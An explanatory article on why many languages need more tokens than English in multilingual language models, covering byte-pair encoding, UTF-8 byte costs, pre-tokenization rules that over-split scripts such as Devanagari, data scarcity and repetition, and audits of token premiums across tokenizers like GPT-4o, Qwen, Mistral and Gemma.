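# Token premiums, the curse of multilinguality and languages with little training text

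## What would it mean for scarce text to count for less?

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text. It reads and writes in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, single characters or single bytes. Most large models use one set of tokens and one set of internal numbers for dozens of languages. This sharing can put a language at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the tokens usually suit English best, so the same content takes more of them in many other languages. The ratio to English is the language's token premium. Second, a model of limited size has to fit all its languages into the same space, which can lower its quality in each of them. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Low-resource languages are already at a disadvantage because little text is available for training. The question is whether these two effects also reduce how much a model learns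 from that text.

### How a model learns from text

Developers gather a large body of text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, and the model works through them, predicting at each point which token comes next. Each prediction assigns a probability to every token in the model's vocabulary. The model computes these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters. Research models have millions of them and commercial models many billions. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have given the real next tokens a higher probability. The aim is to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real next token, averaged over the text. With base-two logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. Giving the right token a probability of one half gives a loss of one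 bit, and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of three.

Developers build the tokenizer from a sample of text before this learning begins, and its vocabulary, the finite list of tokens it can use, stays fixed afterward. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, fills the list by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair of symbols in the sample, so common strings become single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. All the model's languages share this list. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 models with vocabularies of about 128,000 entries, which had to cover 31 languages, mathematics and computer code.

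Loss per token can mislead when models use different tokenizers. Suppose a sentence takes up 60 bytes, the units in which computers store text (a plain English letter takes one). One tokenizer cuts it into 12 tokens, and its model has an average loss of five bits per token. Another cuts it into 20 tokens, and its model averages three bits per token. The second model looks far better per token, but both have a total loss of 60 bits on the sentence. Bits per byte (BPB), where lower is better, divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes and gives 1.0 for both. This makes BPB a safe measure within one language. Meister and colleagues use it as their main measure, but with a reservation about comparing languages. Scripts differ in how many bytes a character takes, so the total loss in bits on the same sentence in translation is arguably a fairer measure.

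Loss falls with more text, and regularly enough that a formula describes it. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trace the idea to Kaplan and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that loss falls as a power of model size and of the amount of data, and to a refinement by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

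L is the final loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other letters to measured training runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) interprets the three terms. E is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters to represent the patterns in language, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text.

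If β is 0.3, for example, a model with a tenth of the text has a last term twice as large, and a model with a thousandth of the text has one about eight times as large. This increase comes from scarcity alone, before any effect of the tokenizer or a second language. Extra text seems to bring similar returns across languages. When Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained models on one language at a time, the curves for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili were nearly parallel. The Hindi and Swahili curves bent away only at the far end, where the models had used all the available text and were training on it again.

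### How much text there is

*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of web text with about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. English accounts for 16 trillion, or 55 percent, and all other languages together for 13 trillion. Spanish has 658 billion, Finnish 73 billion and Basque 3.2 billion, so the collection has 5,000 times as many English tokens as Basque tokens. Oepen and colleagues counted with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 model. Any count in tokens makes a language with a high token premium seem to have more text than it does.

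*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) instead gives word counts and storage size for a corpus drawn from web crawls between 2013 and April 2024. The corpus leaves out English, which has a separate one.

| Language | Words (billions) | Size (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 588.6 | 5,820 |
| German | 262.3 | 1,510 |
| Hindi | 11.2 | 121 |
| Bengali | 6.2 | 87 |
| Tamil | 1.9 | 37 |
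| Icelandic | 1.7 | 10 |
| Georgian | 1.4 | 25 |
| Telugu | 0.89 | 14 |
| Swahili | 0.57 | 3.1 |
| Amharic | 0.24 | 2.5 |

Russian has about 2,400 times as many words in the corpus as Amharic. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has. Icelandic, with a few hundred thousand speakers, has almost twice as many words as Telugu, with tens of millions. The ranking also depends on whether text is measured in words or bytes. Icelandic has more words than Georgian but takes up less than half the space, partly because a Georgian letter needs three bytes in UTF-8 and most Icelandic letters need one.

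All ten have a lot of text by the standards of the corpus, which covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 203 combinations have at least 10,000 documents. In 1,320 combinations, more than half the documents come from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and related sites. So the text is often narrow as well as scarce, and a model trained only on Scripture and encyclopedia articles will have trouble learning how people write to one another.

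For the multilingual training experiments in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues gathered text in 1,572 languages from 24 sources. They found at least 100,000 tokens for 1,329 languages, largely thanks to translations of the Bible. The experiments needed 1.5 million tokens per language, roughly a dozen novels, with a million for training and half a million for testing. Only 252 languages had that much, and only 28 had a billion tokens to train on.

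Developers choose each language's training share, its fraction of the training text, and small decisions can make that share differ from the language's share of the source corpus. *TokEval* (2026) describes a training mix with 30 languages from FineWeb2, in which Russian makes up 18 percent of all bytes and Tamil 0.1 percent, a 266-fold gap. Part of that gap arose because the sampling procedure picked whole documents, with a probability for each language that depended on its total number of characters, which in effect counts document length twice. Russian's share of the 30 languages' bytes rose from 33 percent in the source corpus to 54 percent in the mix.

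### Reading the same text again

When a language has little text, developers commonly let the model read it several times. Sedova and colleagues write the number of passes as

r = h × D_total / D_target

where D_total is the length of the whole training run in tokens, h the fraction of it that goes to the language and D_target the number of different tokens the language has. If a run of one trillion tokens gives one percent to a language with 500 million tokens, the model reads that language's text 20 times.

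Repeated text is worth less than new text, though how much less depends on the setting. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes over a single body of text, and calculated how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token on its second reading was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five passes in runs that were short for the model's size, and after about ten in the longest runs. Heavy repetition can even do harm. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss.

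Scarce text can usefully be repeated more times when it is mixed with plentiful text, as it usually is for a low-resource language in a multilingual model. Sedova and colleagues made more than 2,000 training runs, many of them on German text cut down to between 50 million and one billion tokens and mixed with English. They used French and Swahili as checks. Loss on the scarce text was lowest after as many as 15 to 20 passes, compared with about four under an older rule of thumb. They attribute this to the fresh English, which they say keeps the model from memorising the German. But their largest model had 805 million parameters, and the best number of passes fell as models grew, so the figure may not carry over to commercial models.

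### A common currency

Better tokenizers, more passes over the data and training alongside other languages all change a model's loss, but a change of 0.02 bits per byte means little to most people. Chang and colleagues therefore convert loss into an amount of text. A model's effective data in a language is the amount of text in that language that a model trained on it alone would need to reach the same quality. To estimate it, they train single-language models on one million, ten million, 100 million and a billion tokens, where a language has that much, and plot quality against the amount of text. They then find the amount at which the curve matches the quality of the model being measured. Suppose a multilingual model has seen ten million tokens of Swahili. If it does as well as a Swahili-only model of the same size trained on twelve million, the other languages have helped. If it only matches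 one trained on seven million, the other languages have had the same effect as removing three million tokens of Swahili.

Chai and Xiong use the same conversion to value repeated tokens. Sedova et al. and Longpre et al. use similar phrases for a different quantity. Theirs is a token count reduced to account for repetition, and it is an input to their scaling laws.

Estimates of effective data are uncertain. Many low-resource languages have measurements at only two points, one million and ten million tokens, so Chang and colleagues had to base part of the curve's shape on languages with more data. Chai and Xiong add that where a curve is flat, an error of a few thousandths of a bit per byte changes the estimate a great deal. Large differences in effective data are therefore more reliable than small ones.

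A technical choice amplifies scarcity only if it lowers a language's effective data while the amount of text in that language stays the same. If a model handles Amharic worse than Russian, that doesn't prove that tokenizers or crowding contributed, because a 2,400-fold shortage of text would be enough to produce the gap.

### Three ways to lose

The suspicion that tokenizers and shared models amplify scarcity runs together three claims:

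1. The model reads less content within its token budget.
2. The model learns less from each text it reads.
3. The model has less room to store what it learns.

Any of these can be true without the others, and fixing one may not fix the rest. For example, a larger model has more capacity, but its tokenizer may still split Telugu text into as many tokens as before.

Developers commonly set the length of a training run in tokens, since each token takes about the same computation. If a language needs twice as many tokens as English for the same content, each thousand tokens carries half as much of it. Meister and colleagues note that in their own experiments, models trained for the same number of steps with different tokenizers could be trained on different amounts of underlying text. Whether this hurts a low-resource language depends on whether its text runs out before the token budget does.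 In the earlier example, the language had 500 million tokens and the budget allowed 20 passes over them. A tokenizer that produces twice as many tokens turns the same text into a billion tokens, so the same budget covers it ten times. The model is still trained on all of the text and loses only the last ten passes, which were worth the least and may have been doing harm. A small token budget should therefore hurt a language with plenty of text and a bad tokenizer more than one with hardly any text.

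Splitting words into small fragments may itself affect how well a model learns, even when the amount of text is the same. Two models could read the same Telugu books the same number of times, one mostly as whole words and the other as fragments of a few bytes. The second model has to learn how fragments form words before it can learn how words go together, so it may end with a higher loss. It also makes more predictions per sentence and uses more computation on each sentence, which could help. An experiment can settle whether fragments help or hurt by changing the tokenizer and keeping the text the same. Meister and colleagues retrained some of their models on matched amounts of text, measured in bytes, for this purpose. A correlation across languages is much weaker evidence, because the languages that tokenizers split into the smallest pieces often also have little text.

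Longpre and colleagues attribute the curse of multilinguality to limited capacity, meaning the amount that a model of a given size can learn and store. In terms of the scaling law, it is as if the model had fewer parameters (N) but the same amount of training data (D). The natural test is to keep a language's text and tokenizer fixed while adding other languages to the training mix. The effect could be positive or negative. What a model learns from Spanish may help it with Galician, a gain that researchers call transfer, so a multilingual model could outperform a Galician-only model of the same size. A language with very little text has the most to gain from transfer and probably needs the least capacity.

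## Why does the same sentence need more tokens in some languages?

The same sentence needs more tokens in some languages partly because of how byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds a vocabulary. Philip Gage published the method in 1994 as a way to compress files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to split words into reusable parts, so that a translation program with a limited vocabulary could handle words that did not appear in its training text. BPE builds its vocabulary by counting how often pairs of symbols occur together, which favours the language that supplies most of the text. Several other choices also affect how many tokens a sentence needs, and some of them don't depend on how much text a language has.

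### Filling a vocabulary by counting

The procedure of Sennrich and colleagues starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols within the words of a text sample, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the procedure stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose.

For example, a sample of 16 words might contain 13 in English (*the* six times, *then* five times and *that* twice) and three in Swahili (*maji*, "water", twice and *mama*, "mother", once). These words use eight different letters, so a vocabulary of 11 entries has room for three merges.

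| Merge | Most frequent pair | Times it occurs | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 13 | th |
| 2 | th + e | 11 | the |
| 3 | the + n | 5 | then |

All three merges come from English words. The most frequent Swahili pair, m + a, occurs four times and would have been the fourth merge if there had been one. The finished tokenizer turns *the* and *then* into one token each and *that* into three, but it leaves each Swahili word as four separate letters. In this sample, English averages 1.3 tokens per word and Swahili averages 4.

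If we triple the Swahili text and leave the English unchanged, the pair m + a occurs 12 times, more often than th + e, and the three merges produce *th*, *ma* and *the*. *Maji* falls from four tokens to three and *mama* from four to two, while *then* rises from one to two. The vocabulary has a fixed size, so the Swahili token *ma* takes the place of the English token *then*.

To split new text, the tokenizer breaks it into single symbols and applies the merges in the order it learned them. Frequent pairs come first, so the order reflects what the training text contained. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used this order to estimate the undisclosed mix of languages in the training text of several commercial tokenizers.

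*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes the same competition at full scale. English and a few other languages dominate the available text, so their words and word parts take up most of the vocabulary, and Bangla, Hindi and Urdu can easily have token premiums of three to five. The obvious remedy is to put more Bangla in the sample, which works in the toy example but not always in practice.

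### What a letter costs in bytes

Many current tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters. A tokenizer whose vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes can represent any text, but some scripts need more bytes per character than others. Nearly all text on the web uses the UTF-8 encoding, specified in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003). The number of bytes a character takes in UTF-8 depends on its code point, the number that identifies it. Code points up to 127 take one byte, those up to 2,047 take two, those up to 65,535 take three, and higher ones, which belong to rarer characters, take four.

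In Unicode, the letter *h* has the number 104, the Cyrillic п has 1,087 and the Devanagari न has 2,344, so UTF-8 stores them in one, two and three bytes respectively. The lowest numbers belong to ASCII, an older American character set. UTF-8 stores ASCII characters exactly as before so that existing software and files would keep working. Tokenizers now start from this encoding.

| Greeting | Script | Code points | Bytes |
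|---|---|---|---|
| hello | Latin | 5 | 5 |
| привет | Cyrillic | 6 | 12 |
| नमस्ते | Devanagari | 6 | 18 |

The Hindi greeting consists of four consonants, a vowel sign and a mark that removes the vowel between *s* and *t*. A byte-level tokenizer that has learned no Devanagari merges splits it into 18 tokens, but needs at most five for *hello*. When such a tokenizer does learn Devanagari merges, the first ones have to reassemble single letters before later ones can form syllables or words. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) adds that enlarging the vocabulary does not help with text that the merges still fail to cover.

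Merges can remove this handicap, since a token can hold 18 bytes as easily as five. How much of it they remove depends on how often the language's byte pairs appear in the sample, and on whether the tokenizer is allowed to merge them at all.

### When more Nepali text changes nothing

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, describe building a tokenizer for English and Nepali that used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. They assumed that the training sample contained too little Nepali, so they twice added more and retrained the tokenizer, but the number of tokens per word did not change.

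The cause was pre-tokenization, a step before BPE in which a fixed rule cuts the text into chunks. BPE may then merge only within a chunk. This keeps words apart, so that no token spells *the cat*. Many tokenizers inherited their rule from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That rule treats a word as an unbroken run of letters, which suits English. But Nepali uses Devanagari, in which each consonant has a built-in vowel and writers attach a sign to the consonant to show any other vowel. Unicode, the standard that numbers characters, classifies these signs as marks, not letters, so the rule cuts a word at every vowel sign. The word *nepālī*, with three consonants and three vowel signs, becomes six chunks.

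More training cannot fix this. A merge joins two symbols inside one chunk, so a text always has at least as many tokens as chunks. Regmi and colleagues could therefore calculate a minimum for Nepali without training anything. It is 4.67 tokens per word under GPT-2's rule, and 1.14 if the rule accepts marks as well as letters.

They then trained tokenizers with vocabularies of 65,536 entries on two gigabytes of English and Nepali text, varying the share of Nepali and using each rule in turn.

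| Nepali share of the text | Tokens per Nepali word, letters only | Tokens per Nepali word, letters and marks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.84 | 1.97 |
| 20% | 4.79 | 1.70 |
| 50% | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| 80% | 4.76 | 1.51 |
| 95% | 4.76 | 1.47 |

Under GPT-2's rule, having 19 times as much Nepali in the tokenizer's training text reduced the number of tokens per Nepali word by less than a tenth of a token. Under the corrected rule, Nepali's share of the text does matter, as the account based on counting predicts. With equal amounts of Nepali and English, the correction increased the number of tokens per English word by 2.1 percent, because whole Nepali words took up vocabulary entries that had gone to English.

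The result also holds beyond Nepali. With the same recipe, the corrected rule cut Hindi from 3.36 tokens per word to 1.32 and Malayalam from 7.48 to 2.11, with Bengali and Tamil in between. Under the old rule, all five languages ended up within 2.2 percent of the calculated minimum, so the rule had largely determined their token counts before BPE began. The gains would probably be smaller in a real multilingual tokenizer, since half the training text here was in the target language.

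Regmi and colleagues checked 17 languages written in abugidas, scripts that attach vowel signs to consonants, and found that GPT-2's rule for splitting text into chunks over-splits all of them, including Thai, Burmese and Khmer. The rule doesn't over-split ordinary text in the Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese scripts. It rarely over-splits modern Arabic and Hebrew because writers leave out the vowel marks. When the marks were restored in one sample sentence, the rule produced more than six times as many chunks in both languages. Scripture and dictionaries often include the marks, and developers who are short of text are likely to use both.

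Regmi and colleagues examined the most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Of the 1,345 models they could classify, 63.3 percent used a letters-only rule, and these accounted for 72.5 percent of downloads. Few of the developers probably chose the rule deliberately, since Hugging Face's software applies GPT-2's rule by default. These figures overstate the harm, because a model meant only for English loses nothing and many of the letters-only rules are milder than GPT-2's. The milder rules let a single mark join the letters after it, which cuts *nepālī* into four chunks instead of six. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 has a rule of this kind and needs 3.76 tokens per Nepali word, fewer than the minimum for GPT-2's rule.

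A tokenizer can still split words into many tokens even when its rule accepts marks. DeepSeek-V3's and GPT-4o's rules both accept them, but DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer uses 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, while GPT-4o's uses 2.32. Regmi and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's figure to the small amount of Devanagari in its training text. Its vocabulary is also a third smaller than GPT-4o's, which may explain some of the gap.

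### Equal text, unequal counts

If a shortage of text were the whole explanation, premiums should disappear once every language has the same amount. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, tested this with about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages. Each tokenizer was trained on a single language, so no language competed with English for vocabulary entries. The main comparisons were between tokenizers with the same vocabulary size, each trained on 300 megabytes of text. Arnett and colleagues then counted the tokens each tokenizer needed for FLORES-200, a set of English sentences with translations into all the other languages. Because the content is the same in every language, these counts measure the premium directly.

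The gaps persisted with both BPE and Unigram, an alternative method that starts with an oversized vocabulary and removes entries until it reaches the chosen size. English was still among the languages that needed the fewest tokens. The FLORES sentences were originally written in English, and awkward translations may have lengthened some of the other versions, but Arnett and colleagues did not measure this effect.

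Languages that need more UTF-8 bytes for the same content, on the other hand, did not need more tokens. They tended to need very slightly fewer, with an increase of one in the byte premium (roughly the difference between English and Greek) associated with 3.7 percent fewer tokens. Languages in Latin script, whose letters generally take fewer bytes, needed more tokens on average than languages in Cyrillic. Giving extra training text to languages whose letters take more bytes made no difference either. So the extra bytes seem to matter mainly when a language has few entries in the vocabulary, as when an English tokenizer splits a Hindi greeting. They have little effect on a language with a few hundred megabytes of text and its own vocabulary.

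To find out what did matter, Arnett and colleagues calculated how much of the variation between languages each factor could account for statistically. These are the results for BPE vocabularies of 65,536 entries:

| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Overlap between the tokens in the training text and in the test text | 24% |
| Average length of the tokens used in the test text | 17% |
| Proportion of spaces in the text | 16% |
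| Characters needed for the same content | 9% |
| Bytes needed for the same content | 3% (not significant) |
| Number of distinct speech sounds in the language | 0% |

The top three factors overlap, so together they explain only 30 percent of the variation. Token length also explains less than it seems to, because a tokenizer that uses longer tokens needs fewer of them almost by definition.

Overlap between the training text and the test sentences was the strongest factor, which suggested that some languages had poor or unsuitable training text. To check this, Arnett and colleagues trained new tokenizers for seven languages with very high token counts, including Burmese, Khmer, Maltese and Japanese, on text matched in content with English. The number of tokens fell by about 1 percent on average, mostly in tokenizers with the smallest vocabularies. They conclude that the training text does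 not meaningfully explain the premiums. However, the new text did not significantly increase the overlap with the test sentences, so the experiment hardly changed the factor it was meant to test. Matched text of this kind doesn't close the gap, but text closer to the test sentences might do better.

Larger vocabularies reduced the token count in every language but did not bring the counts closer together. The spread at 262,144 entries was not statistically different from the spread at the smallest size. Giving each language a different vocabulary size worked better. Arnett and colleagues estimated how many entries each language would need to come as close as possible to a common token count, trained tokenizers of those sizes, and found about 85 percent less variance. They call these sizes optimal because they aim to equalize token counts across languages rather than minimize them. They found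 no size at which Telugu, Khmer and German would all reach the same count. Some languages need more entries than others, so dividing a shared vocabulary equally would not produce equal premiums.

### Many short words, or a few long ones

Pre-tokenization is also why the proportion of spaces matters. Most pre-tokenization rules forbid merges across a space, so a sentence needs at least as many tokens as it has words. One FLORES sentence, about a printable chip that sorts cells, has 43 words in English, 44 in Scottish Gaelic and 28 in Finnish. A tokenizer that doesn't merge across spaces needs at least 44 tokens for the Gaelic version, however much Gaelic text it was trained on.

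Finnish has a much lower minimum, but it is harder to reach. The 28 words include *mustesuihkutulostimilla*, "with inkjet printers", which few vocabularies will include as a single token. When the vocabulary is small, long words are split and the advantage of having fewer words disappears. As it grows, more words stay whole and the number of words becomes the limit. The results of Arnett and colleagues fit this pattern. The proportion of spaces explained 2 percent of the variation with a vocabulary of 16,384 entries, which is not significant, and 25 percent with 262,144. They also found that letting tokens span several words reduced both the token counts and the gaps between languages. They attribute a large portion of the differences to the rule that tokens cannot cross spaces, a claim a little stronger than those percentages suggest.

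The effect of word structure is clearest in counts of tokens per word. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) tested six tokenizers on translations of the same texts. English and the Romance languages needed 1.2 to 1.7 tokens per word, the Germanic languages 1.7 to 1.9 and the Slavic languages 2.2 to 2.5. The Uralic and Baltic languages, which express more grammar within each word, needed 2.7 to 3.0.

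Tokens per word exaggerates the disadvantage of languages with long words. Suppose a tokenizer splits the sentence about the chip into 78 tokens in Finnish, which uses 28 words, and 56 in English, which uses 43. Finnish then has 2.8 tokens per word and English 1.3, a ratio of more than two, but the premium for the whole sentence is only 1.4. Arnett and colleagues avoid tokens per word for this reason. They cite a single word of Eastern Canadian Inuktitut that means "They wanted to catch a walrus", which can't sensibly be compared with one English word.

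Comparing closely related languages avoids most of this difficulty. Ukrainian needs 15 to 18 percent more tokens per word than other Slavic languages with similar grammar. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* attributes this partly to a shortage of Ukrainian in the training text. That explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the difference that grammar doesn't explain, and nobody tested it by varying the amount of Ukrainian.

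### How much is scarcity and how much is design?

In an experiment by Regmi and colleagues, a tokenizer with GPT-2's rule used 4.84 tokens per Nepali word when Nepali made up 5 percent of the training text. Correcting the rule reduced this by 2.87 tokens, and then raising Nepali's share to 95 percent reduced it by another 0.50. The rule therefore accounted for roughly 85 percent of the total reduction and the extra text for 15 percent. Raising the share without correcting the rule reduced the count by only 0.08 tokens, because the rule keeps the extra text from having much effect.

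Five percent is a large share, however. Tamil makes up only 0.1 percent of the 30-language training mix that *TokEval* describes. At shares that low, the number of entries a language gets probably matters far more than it did in this experiment. If Regmi and colleagues are right about DeepSeek-V3, a lack of Devanagari in the sample can add nearly as many tokens as the wrong rule.

But a language with a small share of the sample can still have enough text for a good tokenizer, because tokenizers need much less text than models do. Arnett and colleagues used 300 megabytes of English to get token counts comparable to those of the tokenizers behind several published English models. Amharic, the smallest of the ten languages in the FineWeb2 table above, has 2.5 gigabytes, which is enough to train a good tokenizer. Amharic gets few entries in a shared vocabulary when the developer samples text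 roughly in proportion to what the web contains. That is also a design decision, though giving Amharic more entries in a vocabulary of the same size leaves fewer for other languages.

Text is truly scarce for the hundreds of languages that have a few megabytes or less. A developer can count the same text several times to give such a language more entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary, but those entries will suit that text better than any other.

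Some languages still need more tokens when every language has the same amount of training text, so scarcity cannot explain the gaps that remain. Some of these gaps come from using one vocabulary size and one rule about spaces for languages whose words differ. Others come from the languages and scripts themselves. After Arnett and colleagues adjusted the vocabulary sizes and relaxed the rule about spaces, languages that need more characters for the same content still tended to need more tokens, and the number of bytes per character also had a small effect.

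The quickest way to tell whether a language's high token count comes from a shortage of text or a design fault is to increase the language's share of the training sample, retrain the tokenizer and see whether the count falls. Regmi and colleagues found this test by accident. Each of their tokenizers took between one and eight minutes to train on a laptop, far less time than it takes to collect more Nepali text.

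## How large are token premiums now, and what do they cost the user?

In 2026 the median language needs roughly twice as many tokens as English for the same content. Text in a few scripts needs five to fourteen times as many on some widely used tokenizers. Providers charge by the token, so speakers of these languages pay more for the same content. They also fit less text into a model's context window (the number of tokens it can take in at once) and wait longer for answers.

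### Measuring the premium

The token premium of a language L is

P(L) = tokens for a text in L / tokens for the same text in English

with one tokenizer for both counts. At a flat price per token, a premium of 2 doubles the cost of a text, and a context window holds half as much content.

Researchers take both counts from parallel text, meaning translations of the same sentences, because otherwise the difference could come from what the texts say. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) instead compared tokens per character for 24 tokenizers, using Wikipedia articles that were not translations of one another. It found that the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model needs as many tokens per character for French as for English, and 2.4 times as many for Chinese. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) used parallel text and found that the same tokenizer has a premium of 1.56 for French and 0.90 for Chinese. Tokens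 per character can't show what a text costs, because French needs more characters than English to say the same thing and Chinese needs far fewer.

Counts of tokens per word exaggerate the disadvantage of languages with long words, as the Finnish example showed. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) defines the premium as a ratio of such counts. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Somide's ratio is 1.35 for Hausa and 2.26 for Zulu. Câmara compared total tokens on a different text and got the reverse order, with 2.15 for Hausa and 1.62 for Zulu. Somide's cost estimates have the same flaw, since they assume that 1,000 words carry the same content in every language. Somide's figures are still useful for comparing two tokenizers on one language, because the number of words then cancels out.

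### From 2023 to 2026

In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues counted tokens for the FLORES-200 sentences in 200 languages. With the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 then shared, Portuguese had the lowest premium, needing 1.48 times as many tokens as English. The premium was 3.0 for Arabic, 11.7 for Burmese and 15 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. One Shan word for "you" took nine tokens. Charging by the character would not have made prices equal, since Burmese needs about four times as many characters as Cantonese for the same text.

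In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied 22 languages and estimated that OpenAI's paid interface cost close to five times as much to use in many Indian languages as in English. Some languages also got worse results because ChatGPT's context window held only 4,096 tokens. Including a few solved examples in the prompt improved ChatGPT's results in most languages, but most news summarisation prompts in Telugu and Amharic had no room for even one. Today's much larger windows have removed that obstacle, but not the extra cost.

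Newer vocabularies have cut many premiums sharply. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) uses FLORES-200 to compare tokenizers on 25 combinations of language and script from India. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the premium fell from 4.8 to 1.6 for Hindi and from 8.9 to just under 2 for Malayalam. But for Santali in its own Ol Chiki script, it rose from 12.8 to 13.7. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but OpenAI's current models still use its tokenizer, according to the same researchers' companion paper, *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026).

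The improvement also removed a reason to avoid native scripts. Arimbur and colleagues found that, with GPT-4's tokenizer, text in 12 South Asian languages took 25 to 53 percent as many tokens in Latin letters as in the native script. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the two versions took about the same number of tokens in most of these languages.

*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) covered languages from more of the world using NTREX-128, a set of 1,997 English news sentences with professional translations. Across 124 translations, the median premium ranged from 1.69 to 2.15, depending on which of six publicly available tokenizers Serval used. Tibetan, Dhivehi, Khmer and Lao reached 10 to 14 on the tokenizers least suited to them. French was among the 24 translations with the lowest premiums on every tokenizer, but its premium was still at least 1.31.

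Two other audits used different texts. Câmara counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) used 120 short texts for beginners learning to debug Python. The table shows selected premiums from all four audits. A dash means the audit did not include that tokenizer.

| Language | Audit | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 or 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral (Tekken) | Gemma 3 |
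|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Serval | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.09 |
| French | Serval | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.41 |
| Hindi | Serval | 1.61 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.84 | 1.34 |
| Wolof | Serval | 1.62 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Khmer | Serval | 3.24 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 14.32 | 2.43 |
| Telugu | Arimbur and colleagues | 1.94 | 7.02 | 3.77 | 2.27 | – |
| Odia | Arimbur and colleagues | 5.01 | 9.73 | 5.58 | 12.93 | – |
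| Santali | Arimbur and colleagues | 13.72 | 8.93 | 6.44 | 12.45 | – |
| Swahili | Câmara | 1.42 | 1.98 | 1.97 | – | – |
| Amharic | Câmara | 6.76 | 3.83 | 7.69 | – | – |
| Yoruba | Câmara | 3.14 | 4.24 | 4.49 | – | – |
| Yoruba | Roy and colleagues | 2.37 | 3.18 | – | – | – |

For languages with their own scripts, the choice of tokenizer can matter as much as the language. Khmer has a premium of 14.3 with Mistral's tokenizer and 2.4 with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual models, also reports a premium of about 13 for Khmer with Mistral's tokenizer and at most 3.4 for any script with Google's.

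No tokenizer is best for every language, and a large vocabulary helps only if it has entries for the language's script. Somide found that Amharic's premium was 74 percent lower with Gemma 4's tokenizer than with GPT-4's. But Gemma 4's 262,000 entries barely helped with N'Ko, a script for Bambara and related West African languages. Qwen 3's tokenizer has only 152,000 entries but did about a third better on N'Ko than any of the other ten tokenizers.

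The Latin script doesn't guarantee a low premium either. Among the five languages that Roy and colleagues compared with English, Yoruba had the highest GPT-4o premium, above Tamil's 2.09. Yoruba uses Latin letters with tone marks and dots below some vowels and consonants, and the researchers suggest that tokenizers cover these combinations poorly. They produced the Yoruba texts by machine translation and call the result exploratory. Câmara found an even higher premium in the Yoruba version of the Universal Declaration, so machine translation probably doesn't fully explain the high premium.

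The premium depends on the text more in some languages than in others. For Hindi with GPT-4o's tokenizer, it ranges only from 1.53 to 1.72 across the four audits. For Vietnamese with GPT-4's tokenizer, Petrov and colleagues found 2.45 and Câmara found 4.45. Part of this gap may come from how the files store accents. A file can store an accented letter as one character or as a plain letter followed by separate accents, and Somide warns that such differences could double the number of tokens.

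### How a lower premium can come with more tokens

Because the premium is a ratio, it falls when a tokenizer gets better at a language, but also when it gets worse at English. Anthropic does not publish the tokenizer of its Claude 5 models, so Serval measured it through the company's token-counting service. Its French premium is 1.45, down from about 1.57 for the earlier Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet it uses far more tokens than its competitors for the same news sentences:

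| Tokenizer | English tokens | French tokens | French premium | French tokens relative to GPT-4o's English tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51,900 | 70,500 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Mistral (Tekken) | 54,000 | 70,700 | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| Claude 5 | 84,000 | 122,000 | 1.45 | 2.35 |

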